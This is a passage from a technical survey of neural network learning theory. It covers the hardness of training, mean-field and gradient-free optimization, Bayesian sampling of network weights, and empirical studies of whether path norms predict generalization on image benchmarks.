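McDonald and Barron (2024), in *Rapid Bayesian Computation and Estimation for Neural Networks via Mixture Distributions*, review the known obstacles to training. Fitting a one-hidden-layer network exactly to its training data is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it for every data set unless P = NP. For step neurons, again assuming P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm always gets the mean squared training error below a constant times $(md)^{-3/2}$. With $m=d=100$ and a constant of 1, that threshold is $10^{-6}$. Barron's theorem guarantees only an error of order $1/m$, or 0.01 here, and McDonald and Barron point out that the hardness result does not rule out reaching errors of this order in polynomial time when the labels have no noise.

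McDonald (2025), in *Computation and Estimation for Neural Networks via Log-Concave Coupling*, discusses a case that looks harder. Each input $x$ is a vector of $d$ entries, each 1 or $-1$, and there are $d/2$ hidden vectors $w_k$ of the same form. The label is 1 if $w_k\cdot x>0$ for every $k$, and 0 otherwise. If the strong random constraint satisfaction assumption holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn to predict these labels to any desired accuracy. Roughly, the assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm can recognize when large random systems of constraints have no solution.

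A network with a moderate path norm is closely related to these labels. The function

$$h(x)=\frac2d\sum_{k=1}^{d/2}\big[\max(0,w_k\cdot x)-\max(0,w_k\cdot x-1)\big]$$

equals 1 where the label is 1 and is at most $1-2/d$ elsewhere. Ignoring biases, its path norm is $2d$. But the learner sees only the labels, not the values of $h$. An algorithm that always found the best one-hidden-layer network would fit the labels only as well as such a network can. McDonald therefore argues that an efficient algorithm for his class of networks would not contradict the assumption.

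### Gradient descent as a moving distribution

In practice, gradient descent adjusts all the neurons together. The mean-field analysis of this process writes the network as an average, $f(x)=\frac1m\sum_ja_j\sigma(w_j\cdot x+b_j)$, and lets the steps become infinitely small. After a rescaling of time, each neuron $\theta_j=(a_j,w_j,b_j)$ moves with velocity

$$\frac{d\theta_j}{dt}=-\int\big(f(x)-f^*(x)\big)\,\nabla_{\theta_j}\big[a_j\sigma(w_j\cdot x+b_j)\big]\,\mu(dx).$$

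The other neurons affect this velocity only through the function $f$, so we can follow the distribution of neurons instead of each neuron, much as one describes a gas by its density instead of tracking every molecule. The same equation covers infinitely wide networks, and the distribution plays the role of $\rho$ in the definition of the Barron norm.

The factor $1/m$ lets neurons move far from their initial values during training, so the features adapt to the target. With $1/\sqrt m$ instead, each neuron of a very wide network hardly moves, and training resembles a kernel method.

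Earlier analyses give starting conditions under which this flow leads to the lowest possible risk. Wojtowytsch and E (2020), in *Can Shallow Neural Networks Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, proved that it can be extremely slow. They assume that the activation has a bounded slope, that the inputs are uniform on the cube $[0,1]^d$ and that the starting weights have a finite mean square. Then there is a target with slope at most 1 for which the risk cannot fall faster than

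$$t^{-4/(d-2)} .$$

More precisely, $t^\gamma$ times the risk is unbounded for every $\gamma>4/(d-2)$. At the limiting rate $t^{-4/(d-2)}$, halving the risk multiplies the training time by four when $d=10$ and by about 24 million when $d=100$. The theorem holds for every width and every number of examples.

The proof bounds how fast the weights can grow. Let $N$ be the average of $a^2+|w|^2+b^2$ over the neurons, and let $R$ be the quantity that the flow reduces. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

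$$\frac{d}{dt}\sqrt N\le\sqrt{-\frac{dR}{dt}},\qquad\text{and so}\qquad \sqrt{N(t)}\le\sqrt{N(0)}+\sqrt{t\,R(0)} .$$

The weights can grow only as the risk falls, so $N$ grows at most in proportion to $t$. A finer version of the argument shows that $N$ grows more slowly than $t$. The Barron norm of the network is at most a constant times $N$. But for some functions with slope at most 1, the approximation error of networks with norm at most $Q$ cannot decrease faster than $Q^{-2/(d-2)}$. Replacing $Q$ by $t$ and squaring gives the theorem.

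*Curse of Dimensionality in Neural Network Optimization* (Na and Yang, 2025) extends the result to targets with $r$ continuous derivatives, where $r<d/2$. The limiting rate becomes $t^{-4r/(d-2r)}$. In 100 variables, halving the risk at this rate multiplies the training time by 4,096 for $r=2$ but only by four for $r=10$. The limit is looser for steeper activations, and for the squared ReLU the exponent is one and a half times as large.

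These targets lie outside the Barron space, so the theorems do not show that training is slow for the functions that Barron's bound covers. Wojtowytsch and E tested one such function in a simulation, training 1,500 ReLU neurons on 20,000 examples by ordinary gradient descent. When the target was the Barron function $|x-a|-|x+a|$, the risk fell at almost the same speed in every dimension they tried. Training slowed noticeably as the dimension grew when they instead used a target built from the largest coordinate of $x$, which is not a Barron function. This is encouraging, but it is a test on one Barron function and not a proof for the whole space.

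### Training without gradients

De Deyn, Herty and Samaey (2026), in *Mean-Field Model for Two-Layer Neural Networks Trained with Consensus-Based Optimization*, train a population of networks $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N$ together. At each step they compute a consensus network, which is an average of the population with each $\theta_n$ weighted in proportion to $e^{-\alpha\hat R(\theta_n)}$, where $\hat R$ is the training error. Every network then moves part of the way toward the consensus, with random noise proportional to its distance from the consensus. With $\alpha=100{,}000$, a network whose training error is 0.0001 higher than another's gets about 1/22,000 of the other's weight, so the consensus stays close to the few networks with the lowest training error.

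On a noisy sine curve in one variable, a population of 200 networks with 100 neurons each reached a lower training error than Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent. But both methods used a step size of 0.1, which is probably too large for Adam. On 10,000 handwritten digits, De Deyn and colleagues tuned Adam's step size and found that Adam was stable only at 0.001 or below. At those step sizes, Adam was faster and reached a much lower error than a population of 1,000 networks. A hybrid of the two methods converged fastest.

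Their theorem covers infinitely wide networks trained without noise. Each step of size $\Delta t$ multiplies the variance of the population by at most $(1-\Delta t)^2$. This proves that the population converges to a single network, but not that this network is good. Without noise, the final neurons are averages of neurons present at the start, so the result depends on the starting population.

### Sampling instead of minimizing

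McDonald and Barron avoid the minimization by drawing networks at random. They fix the outer weights at $\pm V/m$ and restrict the inner weights to $\|w_j\|_1\le1$. Before seeing data, they treat all permitted inner weights as equally likely. After $n$ examples, the probability density of the weights is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\frac\beta2\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-f_w(x_i)\big)^2\Big),$$

where a larger $\beta$ favors networks with a better fit more strongly. The prediction is an average over networks drawn from this posterior density.

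The standard way to draw from a complicated density is a random walk that visits likely points more often. Such walks provably work in polynomial time if the logarithm of the density is concave, which means that the density has no separate peaks. The posterior has many. McDonald and Barron therefore introduce an auxiliary number $\xi_{ij}$ for each example and neuron, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $w_j\cdot x_i$ and variance $1/\rho$. Once the $\xi_{ij}$ are known, the log density of the weights has an additional term,

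$$-\frac\rho2\sum_{i,j}(\xi_{ij}-w_j\cdot x_i)^2 ,$$

which curves downward. The upward curvature that it has to cancel comes from the second derivative of the activation. Each neuron's share of it carries the factor $V/m$, so a $\rho$ of order $\beta/m$ is enough.

One can now draw the $\xi_{ij}$ first and the weights second. Drawing the $\xi_{ij}$ quickly requires that their own density be log-concave too, and McDonald and Barron prove this when

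$$md\ge C(\beta n)^2$$

for some constant $C$. They conjecture that $md\ge C\beta n$ would do. The method requires an activation with a bounded second derivative, such as $\tanh$, which excludes ReLU. The idea goes back to *Log-Concave Coupling for Sampling Neural Net Posteriors* (2024).

The risk bound holds for a different prior, which restricts the inner weights to a grid. If the target has variation norm at most $V$, the expected squared error is of order $(\ln d/n)^{1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many examples. With exact minimization the exponent is 1/2, and halving the error would take only four times as many examples. McDonald raised the exponent to 1/3 by sampling one neuron at a time, each fitted to the residual from the earlier ones.

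Nobody has combined the sampling theorem with the risk bound, because the theorem requires continuous weights and the bound requires weights on a grid. McDonald explains that the risk bound holds only for a fairly coarse grid, on which the discrete and continuous priors can behave differently. An inequality that he could not prove would extend the risk bound to continuous weights, with an exponent of 1/6. The abstract of the journal version, McDonald and Barron (2026), *Rapid Bayesian computation and estimation for neural networks via log-concave coupling*, contains only the sampling result.

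Even a combined theorem would take a lot of computation to use. With a million examples, $C=1$, and the $\beta$ and $m$ that give the rate $(\ln d/n)^{1/4}$, the sampling condition requires about 300 million input variables. Repeating each input many times can reach that number without changing the available functions, but the sampler then has to handle more than four billion weights.

### Small norms without a penalty

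Penalized estimators have a small path norm because the penalty enforces it, but gradient descent alone does not guarantee one. Suppose all the labels are zero and training starts at the network $100\max(0,x)-100\max(0,x)$. The fit is already perfect, so the gradient is zero and the path norm stays at 200, whereas weight decay would shrink it.

Whether the final norm is small depends on the starting weights. With inner weights of size 1 and random outer weights of typical size $1/\sqrt m$, the path norm of an untrained network with $m$ neurons is about $0.8\sqrt m$. For 10,000 neurons this is 80, well above the value of roughly 32 at which the path-norm bound for 60,000 images becomes vacuous. In the mean-field scaling, the starting path norm does not grow with the width.

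For a small start, the analysis is more favorable. Rescaling a ReLU neuron leaves its function unchanged, and it follows that gradient flow keeps $a_j^2-|w_j|^2$ constant, with the bias included in $w_j$. Neurons that start near zero therefore stay balanced, as they would under weight decay. The growth bound of Wojtowytsch and E also limits the path norm after training for a time $t$ to

$$\tfrac12\big(\sqrt{N(0)}+\sqrt{t\,R(0)}\big)^2 ,$$

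so stopping early has some of the effect of a penalty. They expect only logarithmic growth if the risk falls like $1/t$. In their simulation, the norm leveled off for the Barron target.

Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach proved a stronger theorem for classification in 2020. If gradient flow on an infinitely wide ReLU network with the logistic loss converges in a suitable sense, it ends at the classifier with the largest margin relative to its variation norm. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing and the influence of the initial weights fades. With squared loss, training can stop as soon as the fit is exact, and the result still depends on the initial weights. McDonald and Barron note that stochastic gradient descent provably reaches the lowest training error in networks with more neurons than examples, but that without limits on the weights it is unclear whether the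 result generalizes.

An experiment with squared loss went badly for unpenalized training. Zhang, Zepeda-Núñez and colleagues (2020), in *Learning the mapping x ↦ ∑_{i=1}^d x_i^2*, trained networks to compute the average of the squared inputs, for $d$ between 4 and 60. This target is easy to represent. On the interval from $-1$ to 1,

$$x^2=2\int_0^1\big[\max(0,x-t)+\max(0,-x-t)\big]\,dt ,$$

so its Barron norm is at most 6 in every dimension. Zhang and colleagues used two hidden layers, Adam and early stopping. Without a penalty, the path norm of the trained networks grew like $d^{1.1}$, roughly a factor of 20 over the range they tested. With a path-norm penalty it stayed level.

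Unpenalized training also needed more data. The number of examples needed to learn the sum of squares to a fixed accuracy grew with the number of variables $d$ like $d^{4.5}$ without a penalty, and between $d^2$ and $d^{2.5}$ with one. Going from 10 to 60 variables thus takes about 3,200 times as many examples without a penalty and at most about 90 times as many with one. Zhang and colleagues chose the penalty strength that gave the best test error, which favors the penalized networks somewhat. The value they chose, 0.00001, is several thousand times smaller than the theorem for one hidden layer requires.

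They also tried starting the large unpenalized network from a good solution. They first trained a small network that applies the same function to each input and adds up the results, and it learned the target very well. Then they copied its weights into the large network, set the remaining weights to zero and continued training with 1,000 examples in 20 variables. The large network performed far better than it did from a random start. Its training error fell below the small network's, but the gap between its training and test errors remained noticeably larger.

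## Norms measured in trained networks

How useful a risk bound is depends on the norm that goes into it. Several groups have trained networks, computed their norms, and checked how large the resulting bounds are and whether a smaller norm goes with a smaller generalization gap. In simulations, researchers know the target's Barron norm because they choose the target, but with photographs that norm is unknown and they can only compute one from the trained weights.

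### Learning a single neuron

The simulation by E and colleagues mentioned earlier compares a network with kernel ridge regression at learning a single ReLU neuron, $\max(0,w^*\cdot x)$. The last two columns show how many times more examples are needed to make the error ten times smaller, calculated from the exponent $\beta$ in the fitted risk $n^{-\beta}$.

| Variables | $\beta$, network | $\beta$, kernel | Factor, network | Factor, kernel |
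|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.50 | 7 | 100 |
| 100 | 1.23 | 0.35 | 6.5 | 720 |
| 1,000 | 1.02 | 0.14 | 9.6 | 14 million |

The network's exponent stays near 1 in all three dimensions, which fits the theory's dimension-independent rate. The exponent can be well above the guaranteed 1/2 because a single neuron has only $d$ unknown weights. Every example with a positive label gives one linear equation, $w^*\cdot x=y$, so if the labels have no noise, $d$ such examples determine the neuron exactly. If half of the labels are positive, that takes about 2,000 examples for $d=1{,}000$.

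The kernel method does worse as $d$ grows, but not as badly as the lower bound for linear methods allows. That bound limits the worst-case exponent to $3/(d+3)$, which is 0.23, 0.03 and 0.003 for the three dimensions. One reason the kernel method does better than this is that $\max(0,z)=\tfrac12z+\tfrac12|z|$, and the linear half is easy for it to learn.

The simulation favors the network because the target is one of the network's own building blocks. It shows that training can find a hidden direction that a fixed kernel misses, but not that networks do better on other targets. Parhi and Nowak's spline, for instance, did as well as the network on a sum of three Gaussians. The paper gives no sample sizes or training settings for the simulation. Without the sample sizes, the kernel's exponent in 1,000 variables is hard to interpret, because the kernel method needs roughly 1,000 examples to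 learn even the linear half of the target, and the slope of the error curve may change at that point.

### Path norms with and without a penalty

For real data, E and colleagues used the two image-sorting tasks whose test accuracies appeared earlier. In one, the network separates the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 (from MNIST), and in the other it separates two classes of color photographs (from CIFAR-10). They also trained the same networks of 10,000 neurons on only 100 images of each kind.

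The next table shows the path norm $\|\theta\|_{\mathcal P}$ of the trained networks. The gap is the training accuracy minus the test accuracy, in percentage points. The bound is the leading term of the a posteriori theorem, $4\sqrt{2\ln(2d)}\,\|\theta\|_{\mathcal P}/\sqrt n$.

| Images | Examples | Penalty | Path norm | Path norm$/\sqrt n$ | Bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 10,000 | No | 5,800 | 58 | 970 | 15.5 |
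| Photographs | 10,000 | Yes | 14 | 0.14 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Photographs | 100 | No | 5,070 | 507 | 8,470 | 29.5 |
| Photographs | 100 | Yes | 4.3 | 0.43 | 7.2 | 19.0 |
| Digits | 60,000 | No | 14,200 | 58 | 890 | 1.2 |
| Digits | 60,000 | Yes | 66 | 0.27 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Digits | 100 | No | 1,620 | 162 | 2,490 | 21.3 |
| Digits | 100 | Yes | 4.1 | 0.41 | 6.3 | 25.1 |

E and colleagues report the path norm divided by $\sqrt n$, without the constant that multiplies it in the bound. With the constant, which is 16.7 for 3,072 inputs and 15.3 for 784, all eight bounds are vacuous, because the loss is half the squared error between numbers from 0 to 1 and the gap can't exceed 0.5. The penalized networks appear to have useful guarantees only because the constant is missing. For the photographs, including it raises the reported value from 0.14 to 2.3.

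The penalty still lowers the bound for the 10,000 photographs by a factor of about 400, but the resulting value is about five times too large. If the path norm stayed at 14, the bound would reach 0.5 at about 220,000 examples and 0.05 at about 22 million. Bounds for unpenalized networks are much larger. E and colleagues cite an earlier calculation for real one-hidden-layer networks in which even the best of several norm-based bounds was on the order of 100,000.

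Much of the unpenalized path norm may come from the random starting weights. With the starting distribution that E and colleagues describe, an untrained network has a path norm of about $1.27\sqrt{md}$, which is 7,100 for the photographs and 3,600 for the digits. The four unpenalized networks ended training with path norms between 1,600 and 14,200. Most of this weight produces outputs that cancel one another. The formula grows with the width $m$ like $\sqrt m$, and when E and colleagues varied the width, the path norm rose in the unpenalized networks and stayed almost constant in the penalized ones.

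Training with the penalty found a function with a Barron norm of at most 14 that classifies the photographs with 87 percent accuracy, slightly better than the unpenalized network, whose path norm is 5,800. This is the best direct evidence in these experiments that a small norm can be enough for real data. But the a priori theorem uses the norm of the true target function, here the probability that an image belongs to a class. That norm could be 50, or infinite, without changing the experiment's results.

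### Ranking networks with a vacuous bound

A bound that is useless as a guarantee can still rank networks in roughly the right order, because multiplying every bound by the same constant does not change the order. The usual measure of agreement between two orderings is Kendall's rank correlation $\tau$, which is the share of pairs of networks on which the orderings agree minus the share on which they disagree. It is 1 for identical orderings, 0 on average for unrelated ones and $-1$ for opposite ones.

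The eight networks in the table form 28 pairs. In 21 of them the network with the larger bound also has the larger gap, which gives $\tau=(21-7)/28=0.5$, even though every bound is vacuous. The gaps here are in accuracy, while the bound concerns the squared loss. In one of the other seven pairs, the unpenalized network trained on all the digits has a bound of 890 and a gap of 1.2 points, while the penalized network trained on 100 digits has a bound of 6.3 and a gap of 25 points.

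In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017), Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues used comparisons between trained networks to test complexity measures. They argued that a good measure should be larger for networks that fit random labels than for networks that fit true ones, should fall when a wider network generalizes better, and should distinguish between networks that all fit the training data but perform differently on new data.

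Each norm was divided by the margin. The cross-entropy loss usually used to train classifiers never reaches zero, so the norm of a trained network depends on when training stopped. Multiplying the last layer by 10 multiplies both the norm and the margin by 10 without changing any classification, so only their ratio is meaningful.

"Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning" (Neyshabur et al., 2017) describes an experiment in which a deep convolutional network was trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, with either true or random labels, until the training error was zero. Four measures (the product of Frobenius norms, the product of spectral norms and two versions of the path norm) were all larger for random labels, and the difference grew with the number of examples. In a second experiment, the training set combined 10,000 correctly labeled images with a varying number of randomly labeled ones. Networks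 trained with more random labels had higher test error and larger norms.

The effect of width was harder to explain. On the handwritten digits, 32 hidden neurons were enough to fit the training data, and wider networks had a lower test error. All the norms fell as width increased to 128 neurons. Beyond that, the path norm and the product of Frobenius norms rose again, so a bound based on either would also rise, even though the test error did not.

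The other version of the path norm squares every weight before multiplying along the paths. It kept falling as width increased, but this may have little to do with the function the network computes. Replacing one neuron with $k$ copies, each with $1/k$ of the outer weight, changes neither the function nor the unsquared path norm, since $k\cdot\tfrac1k|a||w|=|a||w|$. But the neuron's contribution to the sum of squared products shrinks by a factor of $k$, from $a^2|w|^2$ to $k\cdot\tfrac1{k^2}a^2|w|^2$. The capacity bound for the squared version contains the width as a factor, which cancels this reduction. Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that none of their measures accounts for all the effects.

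### More than 10,000 networks

A comparison of a few networks can easily mislead, so Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. They chose three values for each of seven settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimizer, weight decay and width) and trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for all $3^7=2{,}187$ combinations. With repetitions and a second data set of house numbers, they trained more than 10,000 networks. They stopped training each network when its cross-entropy reached 0.01 and discarded those that never reached it. Without this common stopping point, the training loss alone would predict much of the generalization gap.

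The table gives $\tau$ over all the networks, its average over comparisons in which only one of the seven settings changes, and its value for changes in depth.

| Measure | $\tau$, all networks | Average over single settings | Depth only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound from matrix spectral norms | $-0.54$ | $-0.43$ | $-0.91$ |
| Number of parameters | $-0.18$ | $-0.15$ | $-0.91$ |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.93 |
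| Sharpness, scaled to the weights | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| The true gap plus random noise of 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

The path norm orders about 69 percent of all pairs of networks correctly by generalization gap, and its correlation with the gap is positive for each of the seven settings, though only 0.05 for the learning rate. The bound from matrix spectral norms, which resembles the one of Bartlett and colleagues, orders only about 23 percent correctly, so reversing its order would predict the gap better than the path norm does. Sharpness, which measures how much the training error rises when the weights change slightly, did best overall.

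One possible reason the norms differ is that a product of matrix norms treats the layers separately. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons, one with inner weight 100 and outer weight 0, and the other with inner weight 0 and outer weight 100. The network computes the zero function and its path norm is 0, but the product of its spectral norms is 10,000.

Some of the path norm's success comes from depth. Jiang and colleagues point out that a measure based only on each network's depth, with random guesses otherwise, would reach a $\tau$ of 0.36 over all networks, almost the same as the path norm. But its average over single settings would be only 0.11, compared with 0.31 for the path norm, so the path norm carries more information than depth alone.

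Such a correlation does not show that a small path norm causes good generalization. More weight decay, for example, could lower the norm and independently improve the test error. To test for this, Jiang and colleagues scored each measure from 0 to 1 by how much its ordering of the networks reveals about their ordering by generalization gap when any two of the hyperparameters are already known. The path norm scored 0.024 and the best sharpness measure 0.054, compared with 0.164 for the true gap with noise added. Jiang and colleagues describe their method as a small step toward separating cause from correlation.

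The path norm that Jiang and colleagues measure uses squared weights, and its capacity bound depends on the width. Their experiments therefore do not directly test $\sum_j|a_j||w_j|$, the quantity in the theorems, or its extension to deep networks.

### ImageNet networks

*A Path-Norm Toolkit for Modern Networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) extended the path norm and its risk bound to networks that combine biases, connections that skip layers, and pooling neurons that pass on the largest of several inputs. Standard image classifiers have all three features, and earlier path-norm bounds did not cover them. One can compute the path norm in a single forward pass by replacing each weight with its absolute value and each pooling neuron with a sum, feeding in an input of all ones, and adding up the outputs.

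They evaluated the bound for ResNets, a family of residual networks, trained on 1.27 million ImageNet photographs with 1,000 classes. If the path norm is at most $Q$, the expected gap is at most

$$\frac{4B}{\sqrt n}\,\sqrt{D\ln45+\ln(2.5\,d_{\rm in}d_{\rm out})}\;\cdot\;\sqrt2\;Q ,$$

where $D$ is the depth, $B\approx2.6$ is the largest pixel value after the usual rescaling, $d_{\rm in}\approx150{,}000$ is the number of inputs and $d_{\rm out}=1{,}000$ the number of classes. The factor $\sqrt2$ is the largest slope of the cross-entropy loss.

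The factor multiplying $\sqrt2\,Q$ is 0.088 for the smallest network, which has 18 layers, and 0.23 for the one with 152 layers. Depth therefore has little effect on the bound itself, which is informative whenever the path norm is below about 10.

The path norm of the 18-layer network is $1.3\times10^{30}$. For the deeper networks, with 34 to 152 layers, the computation overflowed the 32-bit format, which holds numbers up to about $3\times10^{38}$. Gonon and colleagues estimate that the bound falls short of being informative by roughly 30 orders of magnitude. They also tried the margin-based version of the bound, which counts misclassifications, and found no margin that makes it informative.

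If a path norm of $10^{30}$ is spread evenly over 18 layers, each layer multiplies the sum over paths by about 46. For a path norm of 10, the factor would be only 1.14. Golowich and colleagues, and later work on residual networks, removed the exponential dependence on depth from the constant in the bound, but the norm itself still has this dependence in networks trained in the usual way.

Gonon and colleagues repeatedly deleted the smallest weights of the 18-layer network and retrained it, and after 19 rounds the path norm had fallen to about $10^{17}$. Test accuracy was higher than the full network's for the first 11 rounds and still far better than guessing after 19. Even after this $10^{13}$-fold reduction, the bound would have to shrink by another factor of $10^{16}$ to be informative. It is an open question whether training with a path-norm penalty could produce an accurate network with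 an informative bound.

The paper suggests several reasons the bound is so loose. The path norm adds up the absolute values of all paths as if one input could activate every path and positive and negative paths never canceled. A pooling neuron with nine inputs passes on only one of them, but the norm counts all nine. The proof also does not use the fact that convolutional layers share weights across many positions in the image. A bound that weighted each path by how often the data activate it could be much smaller.

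Gonon and colleagues compute a version of the path norm with squared weights, the square root of the sum of squared path products. For the 18-layer network it is 250, against $1.3\times10^{30}$ for the ordinary path norm. They recommend looking for bounds based on such smaller norms, which their theorem does not cover. The squared version ranks networks no more consistently than the ordinary one. It rises to $8.9\times10^{10}$ at 152 layers, whereas in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues it mostly fell as networks got deeper. Gonon and colleagues cite a third study, on simple fully connected networks, in which the path norm tracked the error poorly as depth grew.

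### Test error plotted against the norm

When a model gains parameters but the number of examples stays fixed, its test error often falls, rises to a peak near the point where the model can just fit the data exactly, and then falls again. This pattern is called double descent. Petersen and Zech's fits with 15, 18 and 40 functions are a small example. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, asked how test error changes with the norm instead of the number of parameters.

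They analyzed two models for which the answer can be calculated, linear regression and random features. In a random-feature model, the inner weights are random and fixed, and only the outer weights are fitted to the data. The norm is the sum of squared outer weights. Like the test error, it peaks when the number of features equals the number of examples, so a curve of error against norm moves toward larger norms as features are added, then turns back. Before the norm peaks, the error is U-shaped. After that, error and norm fall together, almost along a straight line, and the second descent disappears.

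The norm alone does not determine the error, because the same norm can occur at two points on the curve of error against norm. In the random-feature model, the network with more features than examples has the lower error at the same norm. This advantage of over-parameterization depends on what one varies, although Wang and colleagues present it as general. Their linear-regression analysis varies the number of examples $n$ and keeps the number of variables $d$ fixed. For uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, a true weight vector with squared length 10, and noise of variance 1, their formulas give a fitted weight vector with squared length 12 both at $n=0.8d$, where the excess error is 6, and at $n=1.5d$, where it is 2. The over-parameterized fit, at $n=0.8d$, has the higher error because it has fewer data.

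Both models have fixed features, so the theory concerns the norm of a kernel method, not the Barron norm. To test whether the results hold for trained features, Wang and colleagues trained one-hidden-layer networks of many widths on 4,000 handwritten digits. They replaced 10, 20 or 30 percent of the labels with wrong ones and repeated each run ten times.

The sum of squared weights and Bartlett and colleagues' measure rose steadily with width, so plotting the test error against either still shows double descent. The path norm rose until the networks could fit the data, then fell. The test error plotted against the path norm was U-shaped for small networks and increased almost linearly for large ones, much as in the random-feature model.

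Wang and colleagues conclude that the path norm is the most suitable measure they tried. But they too compute it from squared weights, and splitting neurons into copies lowers that quantity without changing the function. Some of the fall at large widths could therefore be an effect of width alone. The plain path norm rose with width in the unpenalized training of E and colleagues and, beyond 128 neurons, in the experiment by Neyshabur and colleagues. Plotting the error of the same networks against both versions would show whether width alone explains part of the fall.

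### Corrupted test images

All these studies test networks on images from the same source as the training images. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) trained three types of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and tested them on blurred, noisy or otherwise altered versions of its test images. They checked whether measures computed from the original data predict the gap on the altered images.

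Their list includes an entry named "path.norm", but for these networks it is a different quantity,

$$\sum_l\ln\|W_l\|_F ,$$

the sum of the logarithms of the Frobenius norms. This equals the logarithm of their product, so it ranks networks exactly as the product of Frobenius norms does. Unlike the path norm, it changes when one rescales a single neuron. Take two neurons with inner and outer weights of 1, for which the path norm and the product are both 2. Changing one neuron's inner weight to 10 and its outer weight to 0.1 leaves the function and the path norm alone but raises the product to 10.1. Nakai and colleagues justify the substitute by calling exact path norms intractable at scale, although Gonon and colleagues had computed them for ResNets in a single pass. The benchmark therefore provides no evidence for or against the path norm.

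More broadly, the study found that a measure that works on clean test images may fail on altered ones, and vice versa. Measures based on norms and margins gave mixed results, while sharpness was the most consistent.

Nakai and colleagues also used each measure to pick one network from a group, and scored the choice from 0 (the smallest gap in the group) to 1 (the largest). Three measures of sensitivity to small changes in the weights or the input scored between 0.13 and 0.14. Picking the network with the best accuracy on held-out clean images scored 0.18, and random choice scored 0.39. The uncertainty intervals for the best measures and held-out accuracy overlap.

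Nakai and colleagues acknowledge that the network with the smallest gap may not be the most accurate. When E and colleagues trained a network on the 60,000 digits with a penalty, its gap was 0.3 points, compared with 1.2 without the penalty, but it misclassified almost twice as many new images.
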